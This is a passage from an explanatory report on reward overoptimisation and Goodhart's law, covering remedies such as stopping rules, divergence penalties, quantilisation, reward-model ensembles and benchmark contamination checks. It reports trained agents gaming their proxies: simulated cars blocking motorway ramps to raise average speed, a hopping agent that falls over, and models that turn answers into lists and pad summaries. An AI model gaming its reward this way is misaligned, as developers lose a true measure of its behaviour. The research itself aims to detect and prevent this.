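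Zhao and colleagues had mixed results when they let agents see tests that combined features. On a database task, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

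## Remedies that limit how hard or how far the proxy is pursued

A developer who can't improve a test can still optimise for it less strongly. With Test B, for example, the district did best by keeping the top 3.5% of programmes. But the best cutoff is hard to find when only the score is visible.

### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain geometrically why progress on the true goal often rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised, and use this to derive a stopping rule. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces. Because expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, any reward increases steadily in one direction across the shape. The proxy and the goal increase in different directions, and the angle θ between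 them measures how much they disagree.

The school timetable can illustrate this if every hour of a given subject is worth the same number of points. Suppose the school may use up to 20 hours and starts with four hours of reading and four of writing. The proxy gives 3 points for an hour of reading and 1 for an hour of writing, while the goal gives 1 for reading and 2 for writing. The angle between the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2) is 45°.

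| Stage | Hours of reading | Hours of writing | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| No spare hours left | 13 | 7 | 46 | 27 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 |

While there are spare hours, the school can raise the proxy fastest by adding three hours of reading for each hour of writing it adds, which also raises the goal. Once the spare hours run out, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from writing to reading, which lowers the goal. The goal falls because the school has reached a face of the shape and has to change direction, not because the proxy has become less accurate.

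Each time the path meets a new face, the proxy rises more slowly for the distance travelled. Karwowski and colleagues use this as a warning sign. Their rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the school example, the proxy rises by 3.16 points per unit of distance until all the available hours are used, and by 1.41 after that. The threshold for stopping is sin 45° × 3.16, or 2.24. Since 1.41 is below the threshold, the school stops once the hours are used, at 13 hours of reading and 7 of writing, where the goal is highest on this path.

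The rule guarantees that no goal within the angle θ of the proxy has fallen by the time the school stops. But it also makes the school stop in cases where the goal would have kept rising. If an hour of reading were really worth 2 and an hour of writing 1, continuing to the end would have raised the goal from 33 to 40. The school can't tell these two goals apart by looking at the proxy, so it gives up those 7 points. If it knew that the angle was below about 27°, the rule would let it continue.

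Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids for an agent to cross. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the goal, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The score on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs, so a downturn was common but far from universal. Because the rewards were random, the percentage is a poor guide to proxies that people design.

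The stopping rule prevented every downturn, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. Stopping early could not help in the four-fifths of runs where performance on the goal would never have fallen. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a downturn is essential.

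It also depends on a correct upper limit for θ. If the limit is too high, the agent merely stops too soon, but if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

Machine-learning developers often stop training early, without calculating any angle, to avoid a similar problem called overfitting. A model trained for too long on a fixed set of examples keeps improving on them while getting worse on new ones. Developers therefore set some examples aside, test the model on them during training, and stop when its performance starts to fall. Performance on the training examples is the proxy for the goal, which is performance on new examples.

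The comparison with overfitting suggests that the district could keep rewarding reading scores while teachers mark a small sample of essays each term, and stop pushing for higher scores when the essays get worse. But the check has to cover what the proxy leaves out. In ordinary overfitting, the examples set aside are a fair sample of the goal, but a second reading test would not be, because its scores would keep rising while writing got worse.

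The comparison also fails when capacity increases. Very large models often overfit less than medium-sized ones, so adding capacity can fix overfitting, whereas a school that became better at raising reading scores would only stop teaching writing sooner.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models more often limit distance than time, using the KL penalty with its weight β. The best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

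new probability ∝ old probability × exp(proxy score / β)

Suppose a strange answer is a billion times less likely than an ordinary one under the original model. To become equally likely, it must score 20.7β points more reward than the ordinary answer. That is a large lead when β = 1, but only about two points when β = 0.1. The penalty therefore protects against strange answers only if β is large compared with the reward model's mistakes. A large β also makes strange answers that are really better less likely.

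Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did little more than early stopping would have. At a given KL divergence, it raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different penalty, based on their definition of reward hacking. Their premise is that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar behaviour. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, since the two go together when people drive normally. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.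 Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so the correlation between speed and short journey times had never covered that behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance from normal behaviour by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = average under the new policy of [ new frequency / old frequency ] − 1

Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. They prove that

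true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ] / r

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Under the reference policy, the proxy consists of r times the goal plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal. All three have a standard deviation of 1.
2. A policy at a distance of χ² can raise the average of any such quantity by at most √χ².
3. The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the proxy gain. Whatever is left must be r times a gain in the goal.

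If the correlation r is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy rises by 0.9 at a χ² of 1, the goal must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If further training brings the proxy's rise to 1.1 at a χ² of 4, the lower limit drops to −0.13. The goal may still have improved, but this is no longer guaranteed. A developer can calculate the limit during training from the proxy, χ² and r, without measuring the goal again. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy will raise the limit above zero.

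This penalty uses χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself, which grows much faster when previously rare behaviour becomes more common. This prevents a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed rewards while incurring almost no penalty. In the earlier example, the policy raised its average reward by 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats, but its χ² divergence was about 10 million.

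Second, the penalty applies to the situations that a policy reaches as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can't in general guarantee a minimum true gain. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

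The researchers compared the penalties in five simulations, training each policy five times. The table gives the median true reward. Higher (less negative) numbers are better, and they can be compared only within a row.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
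| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the same proxy gave worse results than the reference policy every time without a penalty, and better results every time with the χ² penalty. With that penalty, the policy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the goal itself for glucose and 84% for traffic, but only 11% for the pandemic, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over KL is small compared with the variation between training runs under the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that χ² is better.

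These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried many penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer who can't measure the goal can't do. The recommended strength in theory is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The χ² penalty on situations also worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions did.

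### Choosing at random from the top

A third remedy, which Jessica Taylor called quantilisation, is for an AI agent to rank actions by the proxy and then pick at random from the top few per cent. She proposed it in a paper summarised in *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The actions come from a trusted distribution, such as what a person might do in the same situation. If the agent picks from the top fraction q of this distribution, q = 1 means imitating the person, and as q shrinks towards zero the agent comes closer to maximising the proxy.

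Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more and which the proxy misses. The trusted distribution takes action a with probability p(a). The quantiliser drops all but the top q of this distribution and scales up what is left, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ new probability × c(a) ≤ Σ [ p(a)/q ] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

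With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the usual level. This bound holds even if all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring ones, and nobody needs to know which actions are harmful.

For example, suppose the district draws teaching programmes from those that experienced teachers would write. As in the earlier tables, scores contain as much noise as real variation. One programme in 100,000 does serious damage, equivalent to a loss of 1,000 points, but always gets a top score. The expected loss from such damage in an ordinary draw is 0.01 points.

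| Share kept (q) | Genuine gain apart from damage | Largest expected damage | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 0.1 | 1.14 |
| 4% | 1.52 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 10 | −7.62 |

A district that always picked the top-scoring programme from a large enough set would end up with a damaging one almost every time. Keeping the top 4% gives most of the available gain with little risk.

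The table also illustrates Demski and Garrabrant's warning that lowering q raises the risk while seeming to improve performance, until a failure that may be sudden. At q = 0.1%, only one choice in a hundred does damage, so the district could easily run dozens of successful programmes and conclude that it should lower q further.

Best-of-N selection offers similar protection. A programme can win only if it is among the N drawn, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. With N = 100, the winner's average score is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has the same limit on expected damage but averages 2.67. Taylor proved that quantilisation achieves the highest expected proxy score of all strategies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely.

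*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds only if hidden benefits are limited. Suppose the trusted distribution contains a few hidden disasters and a few equally large hidden successes, which cancel out on average. The top 1% might include all the disasters and none of the successes. If hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, and anything in between has a weaker one.

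Repeated choices are also a problem, because an agent that separately picks from the top 1% at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The agent can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that computes the resulting policy in polynomial time, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent designing its own successor has no particular reason to make it a quantiliser. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if the trusted distribution makes that very unlikely.

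Experiments have given mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and a faulty tile that registers a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent recorded a similar reward but earned a much higher true one, though with more variation. Quantilising works better when a larger share of the high-scoring options are good. An agent that divided its time equally among all the high-scoring tiles would earn a true reward of 0.72 per step with four good tiles, but only 0.45 with one.

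Carey tried three harder tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. The quantilisers imitated only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They beat agents that maximised the proxy in all three tasks. In the hopping task, the maximising agent learned to lean forward and fall over instead of hopping. But the quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task to meet the conditions of the guarantee. This is possibly because the quantilisers could only approximate the top of the distribution from a limited number of examples.

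### Weakening the reward

When the proxy guides people, an employer can limit the pressure by paying less for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. They assume that the teacher puts some effort into both even without a bonus. The best bonus for each extra unit of measured performance is

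bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × d) / (1 + noise term)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The displacement d is how much unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The noise term grows with the randomness of the test and the teacher's dislike of risk.

Suppose the test is perfect, so the noise term is zero, and the two tasks are equally valuable, with B₁ = B₂ = 1. If they don't compete, d is 0 and the bonus should be 1, the full value of the measured work. If each extra hour on basic skills removes half an hour from higher-order thinking, the bonus should be 0.5. If it removes a whole hour, there should be no bonus. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much and d is 0.75, the best bonus is −0.5, meaning the district should pay less for higher scores. When teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, d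 is negative and the bonus should exceed 1.

Under the formula, a less noisy test justifies a larger bonus if the measured work is worth more than what it displaces. If the two are worth the same, even a perfect test justifies no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine an extreme case, in which a builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and does not mind how they are divided between finishing on time and working carefully. The homeowner can measure only whether the job is finished on time. Any bonus for this, however small, leads the builder to spend every hour on speed. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract is a fixed fee, even when the builder is indifferent to risk. This conclusion depends on the builder not minding how the time is spent. One who takes pride in careful work would shift time towards speed more gradually as the bonus rose.

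An employer who pays a fixed fee loses the extra work that a bonus would have produced, but can avoid some of this loss by dividing the jobs differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another. For example, a school could pay one teacher by results for basic skills and another a fixed salary for everything else. The first teacher then has no unmeasured work to neglect. An employer can also restrict competing activities, as the legal minimum of one hour of writing did in the earlier timetable.

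Another possibility is to cap the reward. A reader's comment on the online post *When to use quantilization* suggests a pass mark. Good teachers who expect to reach it anyway have no reason to teach to the test, although weaker teachers still have one. This works only if the good teachers care about learning for its own sake.

Some business practices fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which were more likely to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, ownership explains the difference, because franchisees also bear the long-term loss if they neglect the business. These patterns don't show how much a weaker bonus improves unmeasured work.

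### Setting the limit without seeing the goal

All these remedies can sacrifice real improvement. If the error is independent bell-curve noise, for example, a shorter search reduces the gain and prevents no harm. Restraint is worthwhile only if the developer has some reason to expect a downturn, and Goldilocks' law provides no way to find the right amount of pressure.

A more serious objection is that each limit depends on a number that nobody can work out without knowing something about the goal. Karwowski and colleagues need the angle between proxy and goal, and Laidlaw and colleagues need the correlation between them. A quantiliser needs the expected hidden harm from ordinary actions, and an employer needs to know how much unmeasured work a bonus displaces.

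But some of these numbers are much easier to find than a better proxy. A developer can estimate the correlation by judging ordinary behaviour under the reference policy, without having to judge the strange behaviour that optimisation might produce. If the true correlation is 0.8, judging 100 independent cases gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.04, provided that scores and judgements roughly follow bell curves.

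Rare disasters are much harder. Suppose a developer wants to use q = 0.01 and accepts at most a 1% chance of a harmful action. At most one in 10,000 actions in the trusted distribution can then be harmful. To establish this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 ordinary actions, none of them harmful, and somebody has to be able to recognise harm in each. For a disaster that nobody has seen, the developer has to rely on an argument that the trusted distribution is safe.

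The right limit also changes when the proxy does. More preference data moves the peak of the gold score, so a KL limit that suits one reward model may be too strict or too loose for the next. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, another online post, proposes setting q based on what is known about the proxy's accuracy, so that the system optimises less in unfamiliar situations. This would avoid a single fixed limit, but it requires estimating how far the proxy stays accurate beyond the cases people have checked.

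Litowitz and colleagues could object, with some justice, that these remedies do not really work "at fixed measurement quality", because judging samples of behaviour is itself a form of measurement. But those judgements only set the strength of the limit. In the glucose simulation, the proxy's error about the price of insulin was the same with and without the χ² penalty, yet the penalty turned a result far worse than the reference policy into one that was much better.

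## Remedies that combine scores, distrust uncertain ones or revise the proxy

The limits described so far leave the score unchanged, but a developer can also change it by averaging several judges' scores, penalising answers that the reward model probably scores wrongly, or collecting new judgements during training. Only some of these remedies count as better measurement, so they have different implications for the thesis that only a less noisy proxy helps.

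### Averaging several judges

Suppose J judges score every teaching programme and the district uses their average. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. (Earlier, ρ was the correlation between score and goal.) The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ². Taking the average divides this by J²:

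variance of the average error = [ Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ² ] / J² = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With ten judges whose errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance falls to 0.1σ². If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 0.55σ², which is higher than with two uncorrelated judges, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

In the earlier bell-curve example, with 100 programmes and as much noise as real variation, using one judge gives a genuine gain of 1.77, compared with 2.51 for a perfect test. Averaging the scores of ten judges gives 2.39 if their errors are unrelated, but 2.02 if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5.

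Averaging is a form of noise reduction, which is exactly what Litowitz and colleagues recommend. Its successes support their advice.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this using five small reward models to score answers and a much larger "gold" model to stand in for the true goal. The five were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They selected the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with using a single reward model, combining the five raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

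With noisy labels, however, the gold score still fell eventually when the researchers averaged the five scores, but not when they used the lowest score or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average. To see why, suppose one answer scores 3 from every model, while another scores 9 from one model and 2 from the other four. The second answer has the higher average, 3.4 to 3, but the first has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance also puts the first answer ahead, because its score stays at 3 while the second's drops to about −0.5.

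Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

combined score = −β × log [ average of exp(−score / β) ]

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the plain average, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. So a developer who already keeps the policy close to the original model needs to worry less about disagreement among the judges.

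In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty twenty times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models, identical except for the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

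On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it. This rose to 87.3% when the choice used the average of five reward models with the same pretraining, and to 90% when the five had different pretraining. These results fit the formula, since models that share their pretraining probably share more of their errors, which raises ρ.

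### Errors that all the judges share

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what a language model learns when it trains against five reward models with different pretraining. About half of a chat assistant's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so averaging the scores made no difference. The researchers suggest that training pushes answers far from the preference data, where reward models tend to extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the one that suits the biased average.

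Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of this a developer could detect. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u. Then

variance of the average error = variance of c + (variance of u) / J

expected disagreement = (variance of u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement means the variance among the judges' scores for one answer. The shared part is missing from the second line. Judges can therefore disagree a lot while their average is accurate, or agree almost perfectly while they are all wrong.

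Using the scores more cleverly cannot solve this problem. Suppose every judge gives long answers 2 points more than short ones. Long answers may really be 2 points better, or they may be no better and every judge overrates them by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies from answer to answer. A developer needs either an outside check, such as an exact test of correctness, or a further assumption about how the judges go wrong.

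The outside check can also mislead if it is another noisy judge, because its mistakes then enter every comparison and look just like shared error. Two checks with independent errors would solve this, but they may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the ensembles. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

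Afrin and Shihab also extend the earlier limit on false gain from light-tailed noise to a panel of judges. On average, the judges overrate the winner of N candidates by at most

√(2v × ln N)

apart from any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Here v is the variance of the average error, or a somewhat larger number if the errors don't follow a bell curve. The winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. With σ = 1 and 1,000 candidates, the limit on overrating is 3.7 for one judge, 2.8 for ten judges with ρ at 0.5, and 1.2 for ten judges with unrelated errors.

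Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises each limit by 41%. To cancel this, a developer would have to halve v. Adding judges can't halve v when ρ is 0.5, because v is already 0.55 and can't go below 0.5. But these are upper limits on the error, so they don't imply that the goal falls as the search grows.

In tests on real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four models from three families were worth only about 1.5 independent judges. They had two small language models write 32 answers to each prompt. Averaging four judges' scores instead of using one judge made the winning answer's score more accurate without greatly improving the choice of winner. It reduced the overrating of the winner by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the shortfall in the winner's quality by only 10% and 16%. The researchers measured quality with another reward model, whose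 own errors would look like errors shared by the judges, so the four judges may have been more independent than the 1.5 figure suggests.

A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers, which avoids that difficulty. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were right. Of 120 test questions, 44 had at least one right answer among the 32 candidates. Selecting by the average score of five reward models gave a right answer for 12 of those 44, and selecting by the best single model gave 9. Using the lowest score gave 13, as did penalising disagreement, which is not a clear improvement on the average. Across all the reward models, using five instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

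### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

A pessimistic method lowers an answer's score when the reward model may be unreliable for that answer. One version takes the lowest of several scores, but it relies on disagreement between them, so it misses errors they share. Another directly measures how unfamiliar the answer is.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this to best-of-N selection, in four steps:

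1. The language model writes answers to some practice questions. Nobody marks them.
2. A small second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations for those answers.
3. During selection, a program measures how badly the predictor does on each new answer. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the practice ones.
4. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and keeps the answer with the highest result.

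They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to N = 512 answers per question. All the practice questions were school mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test questions | Reward score alone | Reward score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
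| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on the first and last sets of questions. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model's internal activations were still useful. When the predictor learned to imitate a random network instead, accuracy on school mathematics at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

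In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also didn't give its result in the required format, whereas the practice answers usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for the right format, which would be less useful where answers have no fixed form.

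Unlike better measurement, pessimism provides no new information about the goal. Nobody marks the practice answers, and the reward model still makes the same errors on the same answers. The penalty only makes the program less likely to act on a high score for a strange answer.

Penalising uncertain forecasts can lead to worse results on average. Suppose the district forecasts a gain of 1.0 from a familiar programme, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1.5 from an unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives 0.8 and 0.5, so a pessimist chooses the familiar programme. If the forecasts are right on average, as they are after shrinkage with a correct prior, the gain from this choice is on average 0.5 lower than the gain from the unfamiliar programme. Pessimism is worthwhile only if forecasts for unfamiliar programmes tend to be too high,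 or if a bad outcome would do more harm than an equally good one would do good. Heavy optimisation makes such overestimates likely, because it favours options that the proxy overrates.

Litowitz and colleagues could reply that the reduced score is a better proxy, since it picks more right answers. But if every rule that improves the outcome counts as a better proxy, the claim that only better proxies help becomes true by definition.

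Pessimism can also guide training. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a common kind of training in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. If the reward model puts a bad answer above the average, training reinforces it. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move each answer across the average:

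margin = (score's distance from the group average) / (features' distance from the group average)

The features are the numbers that the last layer turns into a score. Training then multiplies each answer's influence by 1 − ε/margin, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an answer scores 0.5 above the average. If its features are at a distance of 1, the margin is 0.5 and the answer keeps 80% of its influence. At a distance of 4, the margin is 0.125 and it keeps 20%. At a distance of 10, the margin is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the answer less likely despite its high score.

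A gold model judged the models' answers against reference answers written by people. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model won 15.7% of comparisons before training, 21.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% after cautious training. On general instructions, ordinary training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while cautious training raised it to 48.6%. On summaries by a model of that size, cautious training made almost no difference (66.0% against 66.9%).

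The benefit was largest when the reward model had little preference data. The KL penalty was still needed, since the gold score collapsed when the penalty was very weak, with or without caution. The researchers chose the settings for every method using the gold model, so the win rates are somewhat optimistic.

### Collecting new judgements during training

Reward models fail partly because training moves the policy away from the answers that people have judged. The obvious response is to have people judge the new answers too. For example, if the district's programmes drift towards six hours of practice tests a day, the district can have teachers assess pupils in those programmes and then revise the score.

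Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and a gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and optimised a policy against it. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances.

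Training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far gave the best results. This also meant more data, which is known to help. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, no more than in the first round, also prevented the collapse. The choice of which answers people judge therefore matters, as well as the number.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. The most reliable approach was to restart from the original policy each round and optimise it against the improved reward model. A better proxy could not easily repair a policy that had already overoptimised a worse one. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

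Collecting new judgements is a form of better measurement, so it supports the general idea that better proxies help. It fits less well with the model of Litowitz and colleagues, which describes measurement quality by one number, σε², for all candidates. New judgements help because they concern the answers that the policy now gives, even if they are no less noisy than the old ones. A developer with a fixed budget for judgements may do better to save some for later rounds than to use it all before training.

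Some methods update the reward model without any new judgements. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give it the policy's internal activations as an extra input and keep training it on pairs made from the answers it scores highest and lowest. This raised win rates on a standard test of chat answers by 5.2 to 8.0 points. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a similar method, which discards ambiguous answers and uses the reward model's scores to sort the rest into good and bad. Such updates can help a reward model keep up with a changing policy. But if the top-scoring answer is worse than the bottom one, the update reinforces the mistake, and there are no new judgements to correct it.

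### Matching the remedy to the error

| Kind of error | Example | Remedy | New judgements of the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, and different for each judge | One judge misreads an answer | Average the scores, or penalise disagreement | No, only more judges |
| Due to unfamiliar territory | An answer is unlike anything in the preference data | Pessimism | No |
| Due to unfamiliar territory | The same | Revise the proxy with judgements of such answers | Yes |
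| Shared by all judges | Every reward model overrates lists | Revise the proxy with an outside check that does not share the error | Yes |

Reward models often make the same mistakes about unfamiliar answers, so pessimism about such answers can prevent some shared errors that averaging would miss. But it may not prevent all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated lists, but about one in twelve answers in the preference data was already a list, so a penalty on unfamiliar answers might not have prevented this error. New judgements could have corrected it, provided that the people making them did not also overrate lists.

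## What optimisation has done to language-model benchmark scores

The most familiar outside check on a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. The questions sample a wider ability, such as solving school mathematics problems, and the score is a proxy for that ability. But developers also use benchmark scores to choose training data, to decide which version of a model to release and to advertise it, which puts the proxy under optimisation pressure.

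Most of the evidence is observational, because nobody can rerun the past few years without the pressure to raise benchmark scores. Researchers compare old questions with new ones, or older models with newer ones, to try to estimate how much of a high score reflects real ability.

### Errors that more questions do not remove

Benchmarks do have the kind of noise that Litowitz and colleagues describe. If a model can answer 80% of all possible questions of some kind, its score on 500 of them depends partly on which 500 it gets. The standard error is

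√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. With 50,000 questions it falls to about 0.2.

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, can cause an error that, unlike sampling error, does not shrink as the benchmark grows. Suppose a model that would otherwise score 80% has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. It gets all of those right and 80% of the rest, so its expected score is 82%. The extra two percentage points are about the size of the standard error on a benchmark of 500 questions. If the benchmark grows to 50,000 questions and the model has still memorised a tenth of them, the score is still two points too high, which is now about ten times the standard error.

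The error also depends on the model's true ability, unlike independent noise. A model that can already answer 95% of questions gains only half a point from memorising a tenth of the answers, so contamination helps weak models more than strong ones.

### New questions of the same kind

One way to detect memorised answers is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. People trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

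Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests they had memorised some of it. Even the models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, yet it still solved more than half of GSM1k.

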